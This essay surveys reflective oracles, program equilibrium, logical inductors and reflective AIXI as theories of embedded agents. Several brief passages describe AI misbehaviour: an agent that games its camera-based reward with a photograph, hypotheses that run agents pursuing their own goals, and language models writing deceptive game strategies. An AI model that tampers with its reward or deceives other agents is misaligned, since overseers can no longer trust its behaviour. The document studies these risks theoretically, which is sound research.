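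The post shows that even a time-limited oracle can solve any problem whose solutions a program can check within a similar limit. To see how its method works, suppose a machine picks random values for the 20 true-or-false variables in a logical formula and outputs 1 if the formula comes out true. If no values make the formula true, the machine never outputs 1. Otherwise, it outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. A single query asking whether this probability is above 2^−21 therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution.

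The post also argues that such an oracle can replace running time with memory. A chain of machines can carry out a long calculation that needs little memory if each machine does a few steps and passes its intermediate results to the next in a query. A reader found the proof unclear. The post gives no upper bound on what machines with such an oracle can solve.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

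For a short list of queries, the game may be small enough to write down, but solving it can still be hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and then Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, proved in the mid-2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. With more than two players, an equilibrium's exact probabilities may be irrational, so the result applies to finding close approximations.

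The standard problem in the class PPAD resembles a finite maze of one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor leading in and at most one leading out, and we start in a room that has only an exit. The task is to find a dead end. One always exists, as a Nash equilibrium does, because we can never return to a room we have visited and so the path must end somewhere. The difficulty is finding it. A short program computes where any given room's corridors lead, but if the room numbers have 100 bits, the path may pass through 2^100 rooms.

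A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Researchers know of no such method and generally believe that none exists. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2015 that, for games with many players, finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-complete even if each player's strategy only has to be within some fixed ε of the best.

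Every other way of finding the oracle faces this difficulty too. If we could quickly find an oracle that is reflective on the players' comparison queries, we could read off an equilibrium of their game, and finding an equilibrium in games with many players is PPAD-complete even when each player has only two actions. Finding the oracle is sometimes even harder. To turn the formula with 20 variables into a game, we first have to calculate how often the machine outputs 1, which may mean trying all of its roughly one million combinations of coin flips.

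### Programs that stop at random

Two programs can run each other instead of solving a game, provided they sometimes stop doing so. This idea comes from research on program equilibrium, where each player submits a program that reads the other programs' code. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if both submit a program, known as CliqueBot, that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else.

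CliqueBot avoids the regress because it only compares texts, but this makes it fragile. In the interview Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either program would make both defect.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that later work calls the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on, until one run cooperates without starting another. Each earlier run copies this action, so both players always cooperate.

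Suppose ε is 0.1. The first program always runs, a second runs with probability 0.9, a third with probability 0.81, and so on. The expected number of programs is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/0.1 = 10,

so the expected depth is 10 if we count the first program, with nine simulations below it. There is no upper limit, and about 1% of runs go deeper than 44. A smaller ε makes the runs longer. With ε = 0.01, the expected depth is 100. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the method's problems.

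With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2/3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates 10% of the time, so the defector gets 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.4, less than the 2/3 from not switching. A program can't cooperate only when it is simulated, because it gets the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

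A machine with a reflective oracle could copy its opponent's probability of cooperating without running the opponent. If both players did only this, any shared probability x would be consistent. The random stop leaves only one solution, x = 1, because x must then equal 0.1 + 0.9x. In this game, ordinary programs can reach that solution without an oracle.

In some games, however, simulation doesn't replace the oracle. In the modified Matching Pennies game, where the first player gets only 0.5 for matching on tails, the second player should play heads a third of the time. Suppose each program flips a fair coin to choose its action with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs its opponent once and plays the best reply to the action it sees. These replies are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players choose heads half the time. This isn't an equilibrium of the modified game, because the first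 player's best reply to a 50/50 mix is to play heads every time. The programs miss the equilibrium because one simulated action doesn't show how likely the opponent is to play each action.

Running the opponent twice would give a better estimate, but the programs might never halt. Each program would start 1.8 others on average, and the probability q that the whole process ends would satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.9q². The smaller solution is 1/9, so the programs would run forever in eight cases out of nine.

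### More than two players

The same explosion occurs when a program has to simulate two different opponents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one opponent picked at random isn't always enough. In one of the paper's games, the first player has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If it simulates only the second player and sees a defection, it can't tell whether the second player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third for defecting in a deeper simulation.

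One solution gives all the programs the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence, which give those programs smaller values of T. It then responds to their actions as if they were the history of a repeated game. The simulations can be nested at most T deep, so the programs halt with probability 1.

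With three players and ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average. If the programs don't reuse earlier results, a program with T = 9 leads to 4⁹ = 262,144 runs, including its own.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can support any payoffs the players can jointly achieve, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. They also prove that without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't achieve all the program equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem. A common random sequence is much easier to provide than a reflective oracle, but the players still have to share it.

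Many other papers assume that the programs halt. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), for example, considers only sets of programs in which each program halts against every other.

### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also predict its opponent by reasoning about the opponent's code. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

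When FairBot meets its copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which made it hard for proof-based agents to trust their successors, here implies mutual cooperation. FairBot is written so that if there is a proof that it cooperates with its copy, it does cooperate. The formal system can prove this fact about the code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that FairBot cooperates. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

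The argument still works if the two programs use different programming languages, or even different suitable formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

This table gives each program's expected payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.1 for the ε-grounded FairBot:

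| Program | Against a rewritten version of itself | Against a program that always defects | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2/3 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| FairBot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| PrudentBot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

FairBot and PrudentBot need an unlimited search for proofs, but a real program could check only proofs up to some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves that two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) covers a more general class of agents, but according to a note added in 2021, limited versions of its results for that class have yet to be proved.

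Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas a program can simulate a network without analyzing it. FairBot also gives a definite action every time, so it cannot play a mixed equilibrium. None of these programs calculates which action is best for its player, so whoever writes the program has to build in the right rule for the game.

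### Logical inductors

Logical inductors are programs that learn to predict other programs, and themselves, over time. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced them in 2016. Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. We can think of each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders in this market are programs that run in polynomial time. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

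Traders might buy and sell shares in the statement "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". If the price is 0.3, the statement is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 70 cents. If the price is 0.8, the statement is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 80 cents. When a new statement like this appears every day, traders can exploit any lasting error, so the prices converge to 0.5.

On any particular day the price is a definite number, so the statement is either true or false. The inductor avoids the paradox because a trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price. If the traders together buy at low prices and sell at high ones, their trades cancel out at some price in between, and the inductor can choose that price. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that logical induction relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, while reflective oracles rely on Kakutani's. A logical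 inductor in effect replaces the vertical drop in the liar's graph with a steep slope. This makes the prices computable, but they may be slightly wrong near the threshold.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that its future probability for a statement will be above 0.9, it considers the statement at least about 90% likely. The errors in this relationship vanish in the limit, but the theorem doesn't bound how long they take to become small. Two inductors that play a single game on the fifth day could therefore both be badly wrong about each other, whereas a reflective oracle is correct about both players from the first query.

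Agents with a reflective oracle still have to learn which world they are in, which also takes time. Kusum compares how well calibrated the two kinds of predictor are. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the bits to which it gives a 0.7 probability of being 1 are 1. Kusum proves that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction becomes calibrated on every sequence, as long as it makes forecasts in the relevant range often enough.

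The proof uses dominance. Suppose the predictor keeps forecasting a 0.7 chance of a 1, but only 60% of these bits are 1. A hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts but replaces 0.7 with 0.595 has a better logarithmic score, by an average of about 0.0225 per replaced forecast. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class because it is a machine that uses the predictor's own forecasts. If its weight is 2^−20, its total advantage can never exceed 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9, so the predictor can make this error at most about 615 times.

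Garrabrant and colleagues show in general only that a logical inductor's average error keeps returning close to zero. They prove that the average error converges to zero if the inductor gets suitable feedback. The reflective predictor always gets such feedback because it sees each bit before it forecasts the next, but a logical inductor may wait a very long time to learn whether a statement is true.

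### An inductor with a bounded oracle

*Bounded oracle induction* combines the two approaches. Its main program picks a short program at random, much as Solomonoff induction does, and gets from it a condition that the true sequence of bits is predicted to satisfy. The main program then draws a sequence from its own distribution, given that condition. This requires its own probabilities, which it finds by querying a time-limited reflective oracle about itself.

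The short programs act as traders. If the market gives a condition a probability of 0.25, a trader who puts $1 on it gets $4 back if it holds and nothing if it doesn't. Traders who might exceed their budget lose their influence. According to the post's theorems, no trader within the time limit can exploit this market. Whether it shares all the useful properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture that the post leaves open. The method is computable, but it and the original logical inductor are both far too slow for practical use.

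### Learned models

Practical AI systems learn to predict from data, without a guarantee that they will find the right hypothesis. Today's foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such a model, when it acts as an agent, resembles their idealized agents in one important way, because it predicts a single record of both its actions and its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore calls its theory an "appealing theoretical model organism" for these systems. Copies of the same model are also an obvious example of agents whose choices are evidence about one another.

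This argument relies on resemblance, and the convergence theorems don't automatically apply. They require an agent that plans with its own forecasts and has beliefs with a grain of truth, which a trained network may not have. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which favors actions that earned high rewards in the past. This works less well when the other agents are also learning, because the future may not resemble the past.

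Related experiments have recently tested how well language models handle programs that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked leading language models to predict and classify the strategies of such programs. They also had language models play repeated games by submitting programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximized the player's own payoff, and some were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" that read an opponent's policy as code and respond to it.

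These experiments show that models can use an opponent's code strategically. They don't test whether a model that predicts its own actions along with its observations will converge to an embedded equilibrium, or whether it will cooperate with a copy of itself because its own choice is evidence about the copy's.

A language model can read an opponent's code and make a forecast in limited time, so two models can predict each other without an endless regress. But their forecasts aren't guaranteed to match what they then do. An opponent that can run the model can make its forecasts consistently wrong by always taking the action to which the model assigns a lower probability, just as a data source can do to ordinary Solomonoff induction.

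## How well does this model an agent that is part of its world?

Reflective oracles belong to a larger effort to describe embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in mind. An embedded agent is different in four ways:

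- It has no clearly defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its world.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the world.

Reflective oracles do best at letting agents reason about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who has to map an unfinished road whose builders look at the map and choose a route that proves it wrong. If there are two possible routes and the builders do the opposite of what an oracle predicts, this is the liar paradox again, and the only correct forecast is 50% for each route.

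The oracle lets a world contain its agent, since both are equally powerful machines. The agent needs only the text of a world program and never has to run it. But this works because the oracle does all the calculation that wouldn't fit inside the agent, and the oracle is not part of the world.

### One oracle for agents and physics

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with the agent's own oracle can run the laws of physics. They suggest imagining a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) whose rules refer to the oracle. Our world may not be like this. If an ordinary program with coin flips can simulate our physics, no physical device can be a reflective oracle, because no such program can simulate a reflective oracle.

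The agents must also share the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers come from a fixed point that already takes every agent into account. The paper makes the same assumption about its own oracle and leaves open how agents could approximately predict one another without a shared oracle.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Wyeth and colleagues partly defend the assumption. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and an oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why everyone's reasoning should stop in the same way.

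They consider the assumption sensible for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings don't have to consult the oracle, as long as some machine with the oracle could produce the same behavior. Every computable environment meets this condition, so the agent doesn't need to share its oracle with anyone. But it still needs an oracle of its own, and in a computable world it could have only an approximation.

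The case for a shared oracle is also stronger for copies of one program. If two copies approximate an oracle with the deterministic search described earlier, and run it for the same number of steps, they get the same guesses about every query. Agents from different designers might use searches that converge to different oracles, and in that case running the searches for longer wouldn't make the agents agree.

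### Beliefs that depend on the oracle

Even an agent on its own needs some particular oracle, and the choice affects what it believes. Suppose reflective AIXI has only two hypotheses. One is the real environment, with weight 0.1, where going left always brings a reward of 0.2 and going right always brings 1. The other is a very short program that never outputs anything, with weight 0.9. The oracle can complete the silent program in any way at all:

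| Completion of the silent program | Value of always going left | Value of going right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves exactly like the real environment | 0.2 | 1 | Always goes right |
| It behaves the same until the agent goes right, after which every reward is 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Always goes left |

The second completion gives the agent a dogmatic prior like those in the discussion of unknown games, so the agent never finds out that it is wrong. Those priors came from a peculiar choice of weights, but this one comes from the oracle, and its weights follow the usual preference for short programs. In ordinary AIXI, the first percept would rule out the silent program.

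Dominance doesn't prevent this, because it limits only errors in predicting what actually happens. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an oracle that avoids the problem by giving silent programs no influence on the forecast. Nobody has identified a reflective oracle that is more natural than the rest, so even with a fixed prior, reflective AIXI is a family of agents with different beliefs.

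### What would happen if the agent acted differently?

The causal agent compares the outputs of two programs, W(0) and W(1), which give what would happen if it took each action. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has these programs. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong when an agent must work out those consequences from a description of a world that contains it.

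An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. It knows its own program and the world's, and it searches for a proof of what each action would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 brings more than taking $10, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Consider this statement:

*If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0.*

Suppose the statement has a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the $5.

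The agent with a reflective oracle avoids this trap. Even if it is certain that it will take the $10, its program for the other action still outputs $5.

But someone had to write that program, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work is in dividing the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. This is easy in the examples of Fallenstein and colleagues because the world program calls the agent's program by name, so W(a) can replace the call with the action a. In a simulation of particles, nothing is labeled as the agent. Soares (2015) notes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that it is hard even to say what it means for a world to embed a given algorithm.

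The choice of W(a) also matters when the world contains copies of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose W(a) replaces both copies' actions instead of just one. Defecting is then worth 1/3 and cooperating 2/3, so E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, and the oracle's answer must lead both copies to cooperate. This version of W(a) also meets the requirement to agree with the real world about the action the agent takes, since both copies do cooperate. The oracle correctly compares whichever programs it is given, but it gives no reason to prefer one version of W(a) over the other.

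Meulemans and colleagues avoid the question by making the agent uncertain about its own policy. The agent then considers an action by updating on it, so it never has to imagine its program producing an output that the program doesn't produce. The resulting beliefs about very unlikely actions can still be unreasonable, as in the hardware fault example.

An agent could get better evidence by occasionally acting at random, like the version of Self-AIXI studied by Kim and Lee. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can mislead it too, because an unpredictable action may have different results from the same action taken as a rule. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If the agent steals only rarely and at random, the interviewer may overlook it, and the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then makes stealing its policy, the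 interviewer will see this and won't hire it.

A similar difficulty arises with observations. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, Alice loses nothing by showing it, so a causal agent shows it. But Bob can predict this, so he knows any hidden card is high. Alice then loses $1 whenever the card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never showed her card, p would always be 1/2 and she would lose only 25 cents.

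A reflective oracle doesn't help Alice. It lets Bob predict her policy perfectly, but when she sees a low card, she still treats his forecast as something her choice can't affect. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, she does whatever would have seemed best before she saw the card. Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires her earlier self to foresee every possible situation, which a realistic agent can't do.

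### The boundary between agent and world

Reflective AIXI receives percepts and sends actions through fixed channels, as AIXI does. To show what this leaves out, Soares proposed the Heating Up game, in which a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. A reader of the forum post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015) asked why the agent couldn't just observe its own temperature through a sensor.

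With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can improve on a sensor by running the agent's own program on the current history, counting the steps, and calculating how hot the computer will get. Reflective AIXI can therefore predict that it will overheat. But it can choose only its outputs, so it cannot decide to think less.

People often suggest that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because it can't represent the computer as the source of its actions. Reflective AIXI can consider a world in which an anvil crushes a machine running its program. But it still plans as if it will choose all its later actions, unlike Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI.

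In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to turn such informal criticisms into theorems. In a forum post announcing the paper, Wyeth (2025) reported finding no solid proof of the common claim that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. The paper studies "joint AIXI", which uses ordinary Solomonoff induction to predict its actions and percepts together, then plans with those forecasts.

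Wyeth and Hutter apply the results of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on partly predictable sequences to joint AIXI, treating its actions as the unpredictable part. Even when each percept repeats the last action, joint AIXI can fail to learn the pattern, although AIXI's mixture always learns it. The normalized version of joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, but it is an open problem whether this extends to random environments. The proof of failure assumes the worst possible actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. They also prove nothing about anvils or other damage, so that part of the criticism remains informal.

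In reflective AIXI, machines with the oracle generate both the actions and the percepts, so there is no reason to treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and "perhaps underappreciated" approach to embeddedness, mainly because, with a limit-computable oracle, it may be much easier to approximate than standard AIXI.

The boundary also affects the agent's goals. Soares describes an agent that gets its reward when its camera shows smiling faces. A capable agent of this kind might put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. Reflective AIXI has the same weakness, because its rewards are part of its percepts.

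Reflective oracles don't require goals of this kind. The one-choice agent of Fallenstein and colleagues evaluates the outcome the world program outputs, so it would gain nothing from the photograph. But the world program has to describe the outcome in terms the utility function can use. Soares gives the example of an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent has to learn how its world works, its best hypothesis may be a program based on unfamiliar physics, with nothing labeled "atom".

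We could drop the boundary between agent and environment altogether. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model, an agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a further problem for agents made of parts. An agent that searches a space rich enough to contain other agents may find one that pursues goals of its own. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses form such a space, since they include programs that run agents as capable as it is. The theorems about how well it predicts and acts don't address this risk.

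### Unlimited thought

Demski and Garrabrant consider reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but object that the agents need unlimited processing power. Such agents know all the consequences of their beliefs, whereas real reasoners face logical uncertainty, meaning they may know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what follows.

Suppose that under one hypothesis the next bit has a 50% chance of being 1, and under another it is the result of a calculation that would take a century. After seeing a 1, a person can't apply Bayes' rule, because they don't know what the second hypothesis predicted. An agent with a reflective oracle can find out with a single query, without doing the calculation.

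Wyeth points out that an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator or a notepad. Suppose a correct answer to a hard yes-or-no question earns 1 point and using a calculator loses 0.1. A person who would otherwise guess expects 0.5 points without the calculator and 0.9 with it. An agent with the oracle already gets 1 point without the calculator, so using it would only lower the score. The model therefore can't explain why a real agent would put effort into thinking or acquire better tools.

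Limiting an agent's computing time isn't enough to make it realistic. Soares imagines a Solomonoff predictor that considers only programs that run for at most t steps between observations. To consider them all, the predictor itself must run for more than t steps, so it gives zero probability to any world that contains it. The time-limited oracles described earlier avoid this problem because their machines can query the oracle about other machines with the same limit, but the oracle still has to do the computation that the machines can't.

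A limited reasoner also has difficulty combining logic and probability. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If a program starts with an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new theorem it proves, its probabilities may swing back and forth forever. Logical inductors are one attempt to address this problem.

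Fallenstein and colleagues defend their idealization by arguing that studying perfect reasoners that are part of their world might show which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from the lack of a clean boundary between agent and world. Wyeth agrees that some problems, such as an environment that changes the agent's code, seem to have little to do with computing power. Wyeth also thinks a full theory of agents with limited computing power is a lot to ask for, since it would come close to specifying the best possible program for a given computer.

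But Wyeth recognizes this approach could produce a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a world with limited computing power is limited too. We can let computing power grow without bound, but the result may depend on whether the agent's power or the world's grows faster. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a forum post on the same subject, expects a proper treatment of embeddedness to make theories like AIXI irrelevant or useless.

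Demski and Garrabrant accept idealized models that nobody could run, as long as they help explain something that also matters for practical systems. They caution that what makes a model impossible to run can also make it too different from what it is supposed to explain. By this standard, the idealization works well for mutual prediction, because the difficulty in Matching Pennies doesn't come from limits on how much the players can think.

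The idealization works much less well for trust in a more capable successor. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not every step, and works out the details later. But for an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs, knowing that its future self will act rationally means knowing the exact policy that self will follow.

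An agent with a reflective oracle can evaluate a successor only because it can ask the oracle about everything the successor might do. If the successor is a machine with the same oracle, the agent can predict its output probabilities, even if the successor has better information or a better program. A successor with a stronger oracle would be outside the class of machines the agent can ask about. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computing power the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.
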